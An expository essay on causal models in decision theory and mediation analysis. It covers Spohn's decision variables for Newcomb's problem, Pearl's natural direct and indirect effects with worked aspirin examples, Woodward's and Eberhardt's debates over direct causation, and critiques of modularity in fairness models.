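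The usual graph for this puzzle has variables for drinking and for the scanner's reading but none for the decision. Spohn adds one, which stands for the agent's whole "decision situation", meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to her decision. If she decides before midnight, the decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink gets her $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, which is worth it to her, so she decides to drink and does so the next day without reconsidering.

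Spohn draws Newcomb's problem the same way, with the decision situation as a cause of both the act and the forecast. Eells, who argued from self-knowledge that the agent should take both boxes, had assumed that an unknown factor causes both the forecast and the decision. Spohn drops that factor. If the decision itself influences the forecast, the agent should decide to take one box.

Spohn also explains how to get from this graph back to an ordinary one. When we delete a common cause, its two effects remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Normally the arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the forecast to the act, and setting the act would erase it. Spohn runs it from the act to the forecast, so setting the act leaves it in place. The arrow records only that the two have a hidden common cause, not that the act changes the past, and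 he argues that it shouldn't matter which of them happens first.

A two-boxer will object to that step, since it makes the correlation count in the agent's favour when she evaluates the act. Spohn answers that only correlations produced by the decision itself count this way, and he illustrates the difference with two smoking cases. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises the agent to smoke, as any causal theorist would. If instead the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he says she shouldn't have the desire and so shouldn't smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second case.

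Barnett shares Spohn's motivation and suspects that their theories are equivalent, but finds Spohn's hard to use. The values of Spohn's decision variable are entire models of a decision problem, and Spohn leaves the general rule for choosing among acts unfinished, though he says this doesn't affect problems with only one decision and one act. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* responds to Spohn with another argument for one-boxing, which adds non-causal knowledge to the causal graph.

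The more serious difficulty is timing, which Spohn calls perhaps the weak part of his account. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but Newcomb's agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it.

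That may be true of someone whose principles already settle the question. But then her earlier commitment caused the forecast, and her present deliberation only reveals that commitment. If she discovers that she has always been committed to taking two boxes, she can't fill the box by changing her mind now. Spohn's graph shows that an agent does better if she decided early to take one box, which two-boxers already accept. To establish more than that, he needs the agent in front of the boxes to be making that early decision.

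### How much a better model would settle

Some of these disagreements would disappear if the stories had more detail. If a causal theorist learned that the predictor had read her decision while she was still making it, she would have an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Someone who wants to know whether Barnett's twins should cooperate can ask where their code came from.

Meek and Glymour's reading, on which causal and evidential theorists disagree only about whether a decision is an intervention, would leave no difference in "normative principles", as they put it in a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, finds three problems with this:

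- There may be no intervention to consider. Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because his evidence about it is incomplete. Nothing can then override the usual causes of her act, but she still has to choose, as a robot would.
- There may be interventions of the wrong kind. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in people's muscles sometimes make them take one box. They satisfy the technical definition, but the agent doesn't control them, and it would be odd to evaluate one-boxing by imagining a muscle spasm.
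- Conditioning on an intervention can still give evidential advice. Schwarz takes this point from Reuben Stern.

To illustrate the third problem, suppose the agent is sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that an intervention will settle whether she smokes. She gives equal probability to two hypotheses. On the first, the intervention has a 90% chance of making her smoke and she has a 90% chance of cancer. On the second, both chances are 10%. On each hypothesis, whether the intervention makes her smoke is independent of whether she gets cancer. But if she supposes that the intervention makes her smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, so cancer becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% likely. If she supposes that it makes her abstain, cancer is only 18% likely. She would therefore abstain to avoid cancer, even though she is certain that smoking doesn't cause it.

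Lewis's formula avoids this result by keeping each hypothesis at its unconditional probability of 50%, which makes cancer equally likely whatever the agent does. Schwarz proposes treating causal models as Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The agent then seems able to reach the causal answer in Newcomb's problem without interventions, although Schwarz later wrote in *IDT again* that Stern had convinced him that "things are not so easy".

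In the smoking example, an agent who follows Lewis's formula and one who conditions on the intervention have the same two models and the same probabilities. They reach different decisions because only the second treats her choice as evidence about which model is true. More facts about the causes of cancer could change the probabilities, but they wouldn't show whether an agent who is still uncertain should treat her choice as evidence. That part of the dispute is normative, as are the questions of whether to evaluate an act or a rule when both are on the same graph, and whether to pay the psychologist $5 after the coin has landed tails.

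## How are direct and indirect effects defined?

A contraceptive pill raises a woman's risk of thrombosis, or blood clots, directly, and lowers it indirectly by preventing pregnancy, another cause of clots. Germund Hesslow published this example in 1976 as a problem for theories that require a cause to make its effect more probable. If the pill prevents enough pregnancies, women who take it will have fewer clots overall, yet it still seems right to say that the pill can cause clots.

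Suppose that the pill never fails and, with invented numbers, that thrombosis affects 1 in 10,000 women who neither take the pill nor become pregnant, 3 in 10,000 who take the pill, and 10 in 10,000 who become pregnant. In a group where half the women would otherwise become pregnant, the pill lowers the average risk from 5.5 to 3 in 10,000. In a group where nobody would become pregnant, it raises the risk from 1 to 3 in 10,000.

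The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock distinguishes a cause's net effect, which is the overall difference it makes, from its component effects along particular routes. The pill's net effect is good in the first group and bad in the second. But among women who aren't pregnant, the pill adds 2 cases in 10,000 in both groups. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) gives this stability as a reason to study the direct effect, which doesn't depend on marital status or anything else that changes a woman's chance of pregnancy.

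In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) also discusses the pills and argues that philosophers should stop looking for a single causal relation, because events can be connected in many ways. On this view, "Does the pill cause thrombosis or prevent it?" combines two questions that have separate answers.

### Holding the mediator fixed

Let X be 1 if a person receives a treatment and 0 if she doesn't. M is the mediator and Y is the outcome. Y(1) is the outcome she would have if an intervention set X to 1, and Y(1, m) is the outcome she would have if it also set M to m. E stands for the average over a population.

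The **total effect** is

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here the mediator responds to the treatment as it normally would. An experimenter can measure the total effect by assigning the treatment at random.

The **controlled direct effect** is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. To find the controlled direct effect, an experimenter fixes everyone's aspirin intake at the same level and compares patients with and without the drug. There is a separate controlled direct effect for each level of aspirin.

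No similar procedure isolates the indirect effect. The experimenter would have to stop the drug from acting directly on the disease while still letting it change how much aspirin people take. But the direct arrow has no variable along it to hold fixed. If she fixes aspirin intake, she blocks the path she wants to study, and if she withholds the drug, it can't change anyone's aspirin intake.

Pearl wrote in *Causality* (2000) that indirect effects lack operational meaning because the do-operator can't isolate them. The sociologist Jacques Hagenaars objected that they matter in social science, where many theories agree about people's backgrounds and behaviour and disagree only about what connects them. *Indirect effects in nonlinear models* (Pearl, 2000) quotes Hagenaars's complaint that Pearl "is silent about indirect effects". Pearl withdrew his earlier view in a reply on the blog Causal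 Analysis in Theory and Practice, after finding a way to define the effect along a chosen set of paths without fixing any variables on the other paths.

### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

Pearl solved this by letting the value of the mediator differ between patients. Let M(0) be the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug, and M(1) the amount she would take with it. Then Y(1, M(0)) is her outcome if she receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as she would have taken without the drug. This is a nested counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened that contains another such claim.

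The **natural direct effect** is

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Everyone gets the drug, but each patient's aspirin intake stays where it would have been without it.

The **natural indirect effect** is

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Nobody gets the drug, but each patient takes as much aspirin as she would have taken with it.

James Robins and Sander Greenland had introduced the same idea in 1992 under the name "pure" effects. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) compares their paper's importance for the study of mediation to that of *On the Origin of Species* for biology. But Robins and Greenland pointed out that experimenters can't generally measure these effects, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers then neglected natural effects for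 nine years.

Pearl revived natural direct and indirect effects partly by showing what they could be used for. Suppose a drug causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, and the manufacturer finds a way to prevent the headaches. Patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in amounts that vary from person to person, so no single controlled direct effect would predict how well the new drug works, but the natural direct effect would. The manufacturer has disabled one influence of the drug without fixing the value of any variable, which the do-operator cannot express. By 2014, Pearl was calling the indirect effect "an intrinsic property of reality".

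Even for one person, the natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he receives a drug, and the drug helps him only if he takes aspirin. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing for him. He recovers with the drug and not without it, so the total effect is 1. If he received the drug but took no aspirin, as he would without the drug, he wouldn't recover, so the natural direct effect is 0. If he took the aspirin without the drug, he wouldn't recover either, so the natural indirect effect is also 0.

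### A drug and an aspirin

Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, works through a numerical example in which the mediator is an enzyme. The same numbers work for aspirin:

| | Take aspirin | Recover without aspirin | Recover with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Drug | 75% | 40% | 80% |

Assume there is no confounding, meaning that chance decides who gets the drug and, among patients with the same treatment, nothing that influences aspirin use also influences recovery by another route. The recovery rates for people who take aspirin then also apply when an experimenter makes people take it.

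With the drug, 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70% of patients recover. Without it, 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 24% recover. The other effects follow from the same table:

- **Total effect:** 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46
- **Controlled direct effect without aspirin:** 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20
- **Controlled direct effect with aspirin:** 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50
- **Natural direct effect:** 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.32
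- **Natural indirect effect:** (0.75 − 0.40) × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.035

The natural direct effect is an average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how many people do and don't take aspirin without the drug. The natural indirect effect is 3.5 percentage points, because the drug raises the share of people who take aspirin by 35 points, and aspirin without the drug raises the chance of recovery by only 10 points.

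With more than two levels of the mediator, the same calculations become

NDE = Σ [E(Y | X = 1, m) − E(Y | X = 0, m)] × P(m | X = 0)

NIE = Σ E(Y | X = 0, m) × [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)]

where m runs over the levels. These formulas contain only ordinary conditional probabilities and averages, so a researcher can estimate them from data. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, credit Pearl with the insight that the first formula gives the natural direct effect if the unmeasured influences on the variables are independent, although whether an experiment could test that assumption is another matter.

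### Why the parts don't add up

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.355, which is 0.105 less than the total effect. In a group of 1,000 patients, the drug produces 460 extra recoveries. The direct effect accounts for 320 of these and the indirect effect for 35, which leaves 105 that neither effect accounts for.

They are missing because the drug and aspirin interact. Aspirin raises the recovery rate by 10 points without the drug but by 40 points with it. The drug leads 350 people to take aspirin who otherwise wouldn't, and the additional 30 points mean that 105 more of them recover. These recoveries require both the drug and the extra aspirin. The natural direct effect excludes them because it is calculated with aspirin use at its old level, and the natural indirect effect excludes them because it is calculated without the drug.

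To make the parts add up, we can measure the second one under the drug. Start with the definition of the total effect and both add and subtract E[Y(1, M(0))]:

TE = {E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]} + {E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]}

The first bracket is the natural direct effect, which is 0.32. The second is what patients on the drug gain from the aspirin that the drug leads them to take, which is 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. The total is 0.32 + 0.14 = 0.46.

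Pearl writes this identity as

TE = NDE − NIEᵣ

where NIEᵣ is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from having the drug to not having it. If patients stay on the drug but their aspirin use falls from 75% to 40%, the recovery rate falls by 14 points, so NIEᵣ is −0.14, and subtracting it adds 0.14.

But we could equally have added and subtracted E[Y(0, M(1))]. The indirect part is then 0.035, and the direct part is the drug's effect when 75% of patients take aspirin, which is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.425. These also add up to 0.46. The 105 recoveries count as indirect in the first sum and as direct in the second.

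This makes the question "What share of the effect goes through aspirin?" ambiguous. About 30% of the effect would disappear if the drug no longer changed aspirin use, while about 8% would remain if the drug did nothing except change aspirin use. Pearl describes the first share as the extent to which mediation is necessary for the effect, and the second as the extent to which it is sufficient.

Some papers, such as *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis*, define the natural indirect effect as the 0.14, so that it and the natural direct effect always add up to the total. Pearl objects that the two effects are then hard to compare, because the direct effect starts from patients without the drug and the indirect effect from patients with it. His objection is reasonable, but his own definitions leave 105 recoveries unassigned. Those recoveries depend on both paths, so any rule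 that assigns them to one path is a convention.

The problem disappears if there is no interaction. Suppose the average outcome is

E(Y | x, m) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂m + b₃xm

and the treatment raises the average value of the mediator by a. Then

TE = NDE + NIE + a × b₃

In the aspirin example, a is 0.35 and b₃ is 0.30, so a × b₃ is the missing 0.105. If b₃ is zero, the direct effect is b₁, the indirect effect is a × b₂, and they add up to the total. Social scientists had long used linear models without interactions, where they could find the indirect effect either by subtracting the direct effect from the total or by multiplying the effects along the path. Both methods give the same answer in those models, so nobody had to decide which one defined an indirect effect.

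### Two populations without confounding

Epidemiologists often use the subtraction method. They estimate an exposure's effect, estimate it again after adjusting for a suspected mediator, and attribute the difference to the mediator. Earlier critics had warned that this gives wrong results if something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004) showed that the method can fail even without confounding.

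Kaufman and colleagues constructed two populations in which they knew how every person would respond. The exposure, mediator and outcome could each be present or absent. A person's type specified whether she would develop the mediator with and without the exposure, and whether she would have the outcome under each combination of exposure and mediator. This gives 64 possible types, which they reduced to 18 by assuming that the exposure never prevents the mediator and that neither prevents the outcome. In the first population, they also excluded the six types in which the exposure and mediator interact.

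| | No interaction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.5646 | 0.4696 |
| Controlled direct effect, mediator absent | 0.3793 | 0.1010 |
| Controlled direct effect, mediator present | 0.3793 | 0.5670 |
| Indirect effect by subtraction | 0.1853 | 0.3686 or −0.0974 |
| Indirect effect by multiplication | 0.1853 | 0.1021 |
| True indirect effect | 0.1853 | 0.1617 or 0.0300 |

Both methods are right in the first population and wrong in the second, where one of the direct effects is larger than the total effect. This is partly because 13.74% of people would have the outcome only if they had both the exposure and the mediator, but would never develop the mediator on their own. The exposure normally has no effect on their outcome, but it does when an experimenter forces the mediator on everyone, so they add to the controlled direct effect.

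The true indirect effect has two values because Kaufman and colleagues count an effect as indirect if fixing the mediator would remove it, and this can depend on whether we fix the mediator as present or absent. For example, 15.17% of people develop the mediator only if exposed, and have the outcome only if both the exposure and the mediator are present. If we keep the mediator absent, the exposure no longer affects their outcome, so its effect seems indirect. If we keep it present, the exposure still affects their outcome, so its effect seems direct. For another 2%, the exposure also produces the mediator, but either one is enough for the outcome, so the effect seems direct if we keep the mediator absent and indirect if we keep it present. Only 1% of people have an effect that is indirect in both cases.

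Pearl's definitions explain the two values. The first, 0.0300, is the natural indirect effect in this population. The second, 0.1617, is the total effect minus the natural direct effect of 0.3079. They correspond to the 0.035 and the 0.14 in the aspirin example.

Kaufman and colleagues accept that natural effects allow a decomposition in more cases, but doubt that they are useful for policy. They can imagine persuading every woman on hormone therapy to have a mammogram, but not a policy that makes each woman follow the screening habits she would have had without the therapy. This objection is fair for policies that set the mediator, but weaker when someone can change the treatment itself, as the manufacturer did by removing the headaches.

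Their criticism of common practice holds either way. A researcher who finds the same controlled direct effect at both levels of the mediator can't be sure that interaction is absent, because opposite interactions in different people could cancel out. Epidemiologists also usually report risk ratios instead of risk differences, and ratios don't generally decompose even without interaction. In the first population, the exposure multiplies the risk by 2.81 before adjustment and by 2.40 after it. By a common textbook formula, the mediator explains 22.8% of the excess risk, but it actually carries 32.8% of the effect.

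### Effects along chosen paths

A graph with several mediators may have many indirect paths, and a researcher may want to know about only one of them. Pearl therefore defines a **path-specific effect** for any chosen set of paths. Each variable responds to the new value of the treatment along the arrows in the chosen paths, and responds along every other arrow as if the treatment had stayed at its old value. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

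Suppose we add headaches to the aspirin graph. The drug causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin and also keep them awake, slowing their recovery. Doctors who prescribe the drug also tend to recommend aspirin. There are now four paths from the drug to recovery:

- drug → recovery
- drug → headache → recovery
- drug → aspirin → recovery
- drug → headache → aspirin → recovery

Let H be headache and A be aspirin. Write A(x, h) for the aspirin that a patient would take given treatment x and headache h, and Y(x, h, a) for her outcome given all three. The effect along the last path is

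E[Y(0, H(0), A(0, H(1)))] − E[Y(0)]

The patient doesn't receive the drug or the doctor's recommendation. She takes aspirin as though she had the headache the drug would have given her, but otherwise recovers as though she didn't have the headache.

The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of path-specific effects. In the original graph, where only aspirin lies between the drug and recovery, the natural direct effect is the effect along the direct arrow, and the natural indirect effect is the effect along the path through aspirin.

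Path-specific effects can be harder to estimate than direct or indirect effects. Pearl notes that a researcher generally can't calculate the effect along a path like the last one from data, even without confounding. She would need to know how the headache a patient would have with the drug is related to the headache the same patient would have without it, but she can observe only one of them for each patient.

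## Does "direct" mean anything apart from a chosen list of variables?

When we added headaches to the aspirin graph, part of the drug's direct effect on recovery became an effect through headaches, although the drug and the patients had not changed. A critic of the split can add intermediate variables to any arrow in the same way. Changes in the blood come between taking a drug and recovering, chemical reactions come between those, and so on. If "direct" means that nothing lies between cause and effect, hardly any effect that scientists study is direct. If it means that nothing on the researcher's list lies between them, she can make a direct effect indirect by lengthening the list. The critic concludes that, either way, "direct" describes a diagram rather than the world.

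### Woodward's definition

The philosopher James Woodward accepts part of this charge. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he defines direct causes only relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Z relative to a set V if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Z, or its probabilities, while other interventions hold all the other variables in V constant. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* examines this definition.

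For Woodward, X counts as a direct cause if it makes a difference at some setting of the other variables. Filling a car's tank won't help the motor start if the battery is dead, but it is still a direct cause of the motor starting, because it matters when the battery is charged. He also allows interventions that nobody can carry out, so he counts the Moon's gravity as a cause of the tides.

Suppose the set of variables contains only a light switch and a lamp. Flipping the switch changes the lamp, so the switch is a direct cause. If the set also includes the current that reaches the lamp, an electrician testing for a direct effect has to keep that current steady, perhaps by connecting the lamp to a battery. Flipping the switch then doesn't affect the lamp, so relative to the larger set, the switch is only an indirect cause of the lamp lighting.

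Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a list of variables, and two alternatives that avoid this fail. The first calls X a direct cause of Z if it is one on at least one list. The switch would then be a direct cause of both the current and the lamp, and the current would be a direct cause of the lamp. A graph with all three arrows predicts that flipping the switch changes the lamp even when the current is held steady, which is false. The second requires that nothing lie between a direct cause and its effect. Nearly every graph in medicine or economics would then be wrong, including those that correctly predict what a treatment will do.

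### Is all causation relative to a list?

In a 2007 review, Michael Strevens objected that Woodward's account seemed to make whether X causes Z at all, and not just whether it does so directly, depend on which variables someone has chosen to include. Woodward calls X a "contributing cause" of Z if, roughly, a chain of direct causes runs from X to Z and changing X changes Z when the variables off the chain stay fixed. Woodward had defined this, like direct causation, relative to a list of variables.

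*Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) describes the resulting exchange, in which Woodward replied that only direct causation is relative to the chosen list of variables. On his account, X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if a correct graph for at least one list, known or unknown, would represent it as one. On both lists above, the switch is a cause of the lamp lighting, and adding the current changes only whether it is a direct cause.

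This reply requires that adding variables never turns a cause into a non-cause. Strevens argued that it sometimes does. In his example, a careless experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also damages their hearts. On a short list that omits hardened arteries, according to Strevens, the salty food counts as an intervention on water drinking, so bottled water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding hardened arteries to the list shows that salt affects the heart through the arteries, so the salty food no longer counts as an intervention and bottled water no longer counts as a cause.

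McCain answers that the salty food never counted as an intervention. Even if the list contains only salt, water and heart disease, an experimenter could give everyone the same amount of water, vary the salt, and find that heart disease changes. In a harder version from Strevens, salty food sometimes leads people to drink red wine instead of water, and the wine offsets the damage. The experimenter could still detect the effect of salt by making people drink so much water that they don't want wine. This seems right. Whether something is a proper intervention depends on everything it does, including through variables nobody has listed.

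Woodward's reply has a different problem. Exercise heats the body directly and cools it by making us sweat. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly. If the list contains only exercise and temperature, exercise isn't a direct cause of temperature, because changing exercise alone doesn't change temperature. If the list also contains sweating, exercise is a direct cause, so on Woodward's reply it is a cause without qualification. Relative to the short list, exercise is therefore a cause of temperature with no variable in between, but not a direct cause. This distinction is awkward for a theory that explains causation by what we could change, because it makes no difference to what anyone could do with exercise and temperature alone.

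One way to remove the awkwardness is to accept that all causation is relative to a list of variables. One reason to accept this is that we want causal knowledge so that we can change things, and someone who knows only that exercise "causes" temperature doesn't know that she would have to prevent sweating to see the effect. Another is that an intervention comes from outside the system it changes, so every causal claim assumes a boundary between a system and its surroundings, and the universe as a whole has no surroundings. On this view, a person chooses the boundary, but once she has chosen it, the facts about what would change what are objective.

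The view is consistent, but it gives up more than the practical argument requires. Exercise heats the body whether or not anyone has listed sweating as a variable. A doctor who knows this, even though sweating can hide the heating, can predict what will happen to a patient who can't sweat.

Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, proposes an account of what makes such claims true. We assign variables to separate parts of a physical system at particular times. To find what would have happened if one part had been different, we take the complete physical state of the world at that time, change only that part, and work out what the laws of nature would produce from there. We don't ask how the world got into the altered state, so we need no small miracles. Hall allows that many lists may be equally good. For example, there is no uniquely correct way to divide up the water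 in a set of rapids. But even if the choice of list is partly arbitrary, the laws still determine how the chosen parts affect each other.

### Two models that surgical experiments can't separate

Eberhardt constructs a case in which a longer list of variables does more than add a step to a path. His two models each have three observed variables and two unobserved ones. Suppose the observed variables are a drug, aspirin and recovery, and the unobserved ones are two inherited traits, u and v. In both models, the drug affects aspirin use, which affects recovery. Trait u influences who takes the drug and who recovers, and trait v influences who takes aspirin and who recovers. The "triangle" model also has an arrow straight from the drug to recovery, which the "chain" model lacks.

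In both models, 30% of people have u and, independently, 40% have v. The models differ in only two numbers, which concern people with trait u who take both the drug and aspirin. In the chain model, 80% of these people recover. In the triangle model, 65% recover if they have v and 90% recover if they don't. Here are the recoveries among 1,000 people with trait u, all of whom take aspirin:

| | With trait v (400 people) | Without trait v (600 people) | All |
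|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, either model | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Drug, chain model | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Drug, triangle model | 260 | 540 | 800 |

In the triangle model, the drug prevents 60 recoveries in one group and adds 60 in the other. A researcher who can't observe the traits sees 800 recoveries every time.

She can observe people without interfering, randomise any one of the three observed variables, or randomise any two of them. Eberhardt states that all seven procedures produce exactly the same statistics in both models. If she randomises the drug and aspirin together, 40% of each group will have trait v, so the drug's benefits and harms cancel. Observation alone doesn't distinguish the models either. Among people on the drug, 80% take aspirin whether or not they have v, so those who take both still include 40% with v.

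By Woodward's definition, the drug is therefore not a direct cause of recovery in either model, relative to the three observed variables. If the two traits are added to the list, the drug is a direct cause relative to all five variables, but only in the triangle model. This is because, for someone who has both traits and takes aspirin, the drug lowers the probability of recovery from 0.8 to 0.65 in the triangle model and leaves it at 0.8 in the chain model.

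The drug example is a bigger problem for the notion of a direct cause than the lamp example. Because the current lies between the switch and the lamp, adding it replaces an arrow with a longer path, but the shorter list already correctly showed that the switch affects the lamp. Adding the traits, which don't lie between the drug and recovery, creates a new direct arrow from the drug to recovery.

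The case also differs from exercise and sweating, where blocking one route reveals the other. When the researcher sets both the drug and aspirin, only the direct arrow from the drug to recovery remains, and she still finds no effect. So the critic can say that the list of variables affects whether there is any direct influence, as well as what lies between a cause and its effect.

One reply is that such an exact balance is too unlikely to worry about, since its probability would be zero if we picked the model's numbers at random. Researchers often assume "faithfulness", which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies that they are. The triangle model violates a strengthened version of this assumption that also covers experiments. But Eberhardt points out that an approximate balance is enough to mislead someone with a limited sample, and that violations may be less unusual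 in systems with feedback. The hidden effect can also be large. In a deterministic version of the models, it can be the difference between certain recovery and no recovery.

Another reply is that the researcher could use a "soft" intervention, which changes a variable without overriding its usual causes, as when someone adds $5,000 to everybody's income. Suppose she raises aspirin use from 80% to 85% among people who take the drug and have trait v. A slightly larger share of the people who take both the drug and aspirin would then have v, and in the triangle model that group's recovery rate would fall from 80% to about 79.8%. A large enough study could detect this drop.

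But it is hard to see how she would target people with a trait she can't observe. Woodward's definition also doesn't allow soft interventions on aspirin as a test of whether the drug is a direct cause. Eberhardt notes the odd result that an ingenious scientist could demonstrate a direct effect which, by the definition, doesn't exist.

### What stays the same on a longer list

The critic is right that whether the drug has a direct effect on recovery depends on the list of variables. But the claim that the drug has an effect on recovery that doesn't go through aspirin doesn't depend on the list. In Pearl's example from the previous section, the natural direct effect was 32 percentage points. Suppose a researcher discovers that all of it goes through an enzyme. She will replace the arrow from the drug to recovery with a path through the enzyme, but the effect that doesn't go through aspirin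 will still be 32 points, because the enzyme responds to the drug whether or not it is on the graph.

The total effect of 46 points doesn't change either, because it is defined only in terms of the drug and recovery. New variables can still change a researcher's estimates. If she finds a trait that influences both aspirin use and recovery, she may have to correct the 32 points, but that would mean her original figure was wrong.

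We can check this against Eberhardt's two models. In both, the drug raises the overall recovery rate from about 60% to 75%, but its average effect is zero when aspirin use is fixed at either level, whether or not we include the traits. When we do include them, we see that the zero in the triangle model is an average of harms and benefits. So the researcher with the short list was right that the drug makes no difference on average when she fixes aspirin use, but she would have been wrong to infer that it makes no difference to anyone.

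The natural direct effect, however, differs between the models. Take 1,000 people with trait u in the triangle model. Without the drug, 320 of the 400 people with v and 120 of the 600 without it would take aspirin. If we give everyone the drug and leave their aspirin use unchanged, we lose 48 recoveries (15% of 320) and gain 12 (10% of 120), a net loss of 36. Since 30% of the population has trait u, the natural direct effect is about −1.1 percentage points, assuming that nothing apart from v affects both aspirin use and recovery. In the chain model, it is zero. The effect doesn't depend on which variables the researcher lists, although she can't determine it from her seven procedures.

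The direct effect isn't an artefact, even though, as a critic might point out, someone still has to choose aspirin as the mediator. Someone also has to choose which two towns to measure the distance between, and that doesn't make the distance an artefact.

The alternatives do have to be clear, though. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* describes a pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. The claim that Alice would peck at a chip if it were red is true if we keep the factory's production fixed, because any red chip would be scarlet, but false if the chip could be any colour, because it might be another shade of red. The variables are the same in both cases. Similarly, the effect of withholding aspirin may depend on whether patients can take a different painkiller.

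### Variables that can't be set separately

So far we have assumed that a researcher could, in principle, set each variable without changing the others. This is impossible if the variables overlap. An apple's being red depends on its being crimson, but being crimson doesn't cause it to be red, and nobody can make it stop being red while keeping it crimson. McDonald therefore requires the variables in a causal model to be distinct, meaning roughly that their values are not related by logic, by meaning, or as part and whole.

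Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that causal models of discrimination break this kind of requirement. Researchers in machine learning use such models to define when a predictive program treats groups fairly. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to enter. Pearl's graph has an arrow from sex to admission and a path from sex to admission through choice of department. He interprets the direct effect as intentional discrimination.

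To separate the two effects, we have to assume **modularity**, which means that each mechanism in the graph could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails because sex, as a social category, partly consists of the things the graph shows as its effects. For example, our society treats mathematics as a male subject, and on their view this is part of what it means to be male in our society rather than an effect of being male.

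They compare this to religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the graph is modular, all Catholics could replace Mass with a Saturday service at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means or how it produces its other effects. One person can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic, but if all Catholics stopped, Catholicism would have become a different religion.

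Nancy Cartwright and the economist James Heckman had already questioned whether mechanisms can always change separately. Cartwright's example was a carburettor, whose equations for gas flow are too entangled to alter one at a time. Pearl answered that we can suppose an intervention without having a tool to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that a missing tool isn't the problem with social categories. If we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what is left isn't water, so studying it won't tell us how water behaves.

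This argument is strong against anyone who wants to know the effect of sex apart from its social meaning, or who uses today's graph to predict admissions in a society where that meaning has changed. It is weaker against a narrower question about one decision. Suppose an admissions office receives pairs of applications that are identical except for stated sex. Changing that word on the form doesn't change what anyone associates with men or women, so any difference in admissions is a well-defined effect of the word.

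Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could run a similar test by telling a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility. They deny that the test would isolate the effect of "Catholic", because the decision-maker would still respond to the category's usual associations. But someone who wants to know whether the office treats applicants differently may be asking about that response.

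A defender of Pearl's graph could add that its variable is an individual's choice of department, and that a woman who applies to study mathematics is no less a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that a causal graph is supposed to describe general relations between categories, not just individual cases. Their argument applies to Berkeley only if the general pattern of applications is part of the category of sex. A correlation between the two isn't enough to show this, since causes and effects are also correlated.

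### One algorithm in two places

The logical account has a similar problem with the twins who run the same code. Suppose a graph has one variable for the output of the agent's decision function and another for the output of her twin's. If the functions and their inputs are the same, both variables stand for the same mathematical fact. The graph then breaks the rule about distinct variables, and nobody could set one output while holding the other fixed.

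A follower of FDT can reply by drawing one variable for the function's output, with arrows to the agent's act and the twin's act. The acts are distinct because either machine could jam. We can then divide the effect of changing the output from "defect" to "cooperate" between the two acts. If the twin's machine is stuck on "defect", the agent loses $1,000 by cooperating. If her own machine is stuck on "defect" and only the twin's act changes, she gains $1,000,000. The two effects add up to the total effect, a gain of $999,000. This reply deals with the duplicate variable, but it still relies on arrows from a mathematical fact to physical events, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of such arrows.

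Another of McDonald's examples suggests that even whether the acts are distinct depends on what we hold fixed. A switch lights one lamp when it is up and another when it is down. Only one piece of copper wire is available to complete a circuit, so the lamps can't both be on at once. If we hold the number of wires fixed, "the first lamp is on" and "the second lamp is on" are two values of one variable. If someone could add another piece of wire, both lamps could be on, and we would need two variables.

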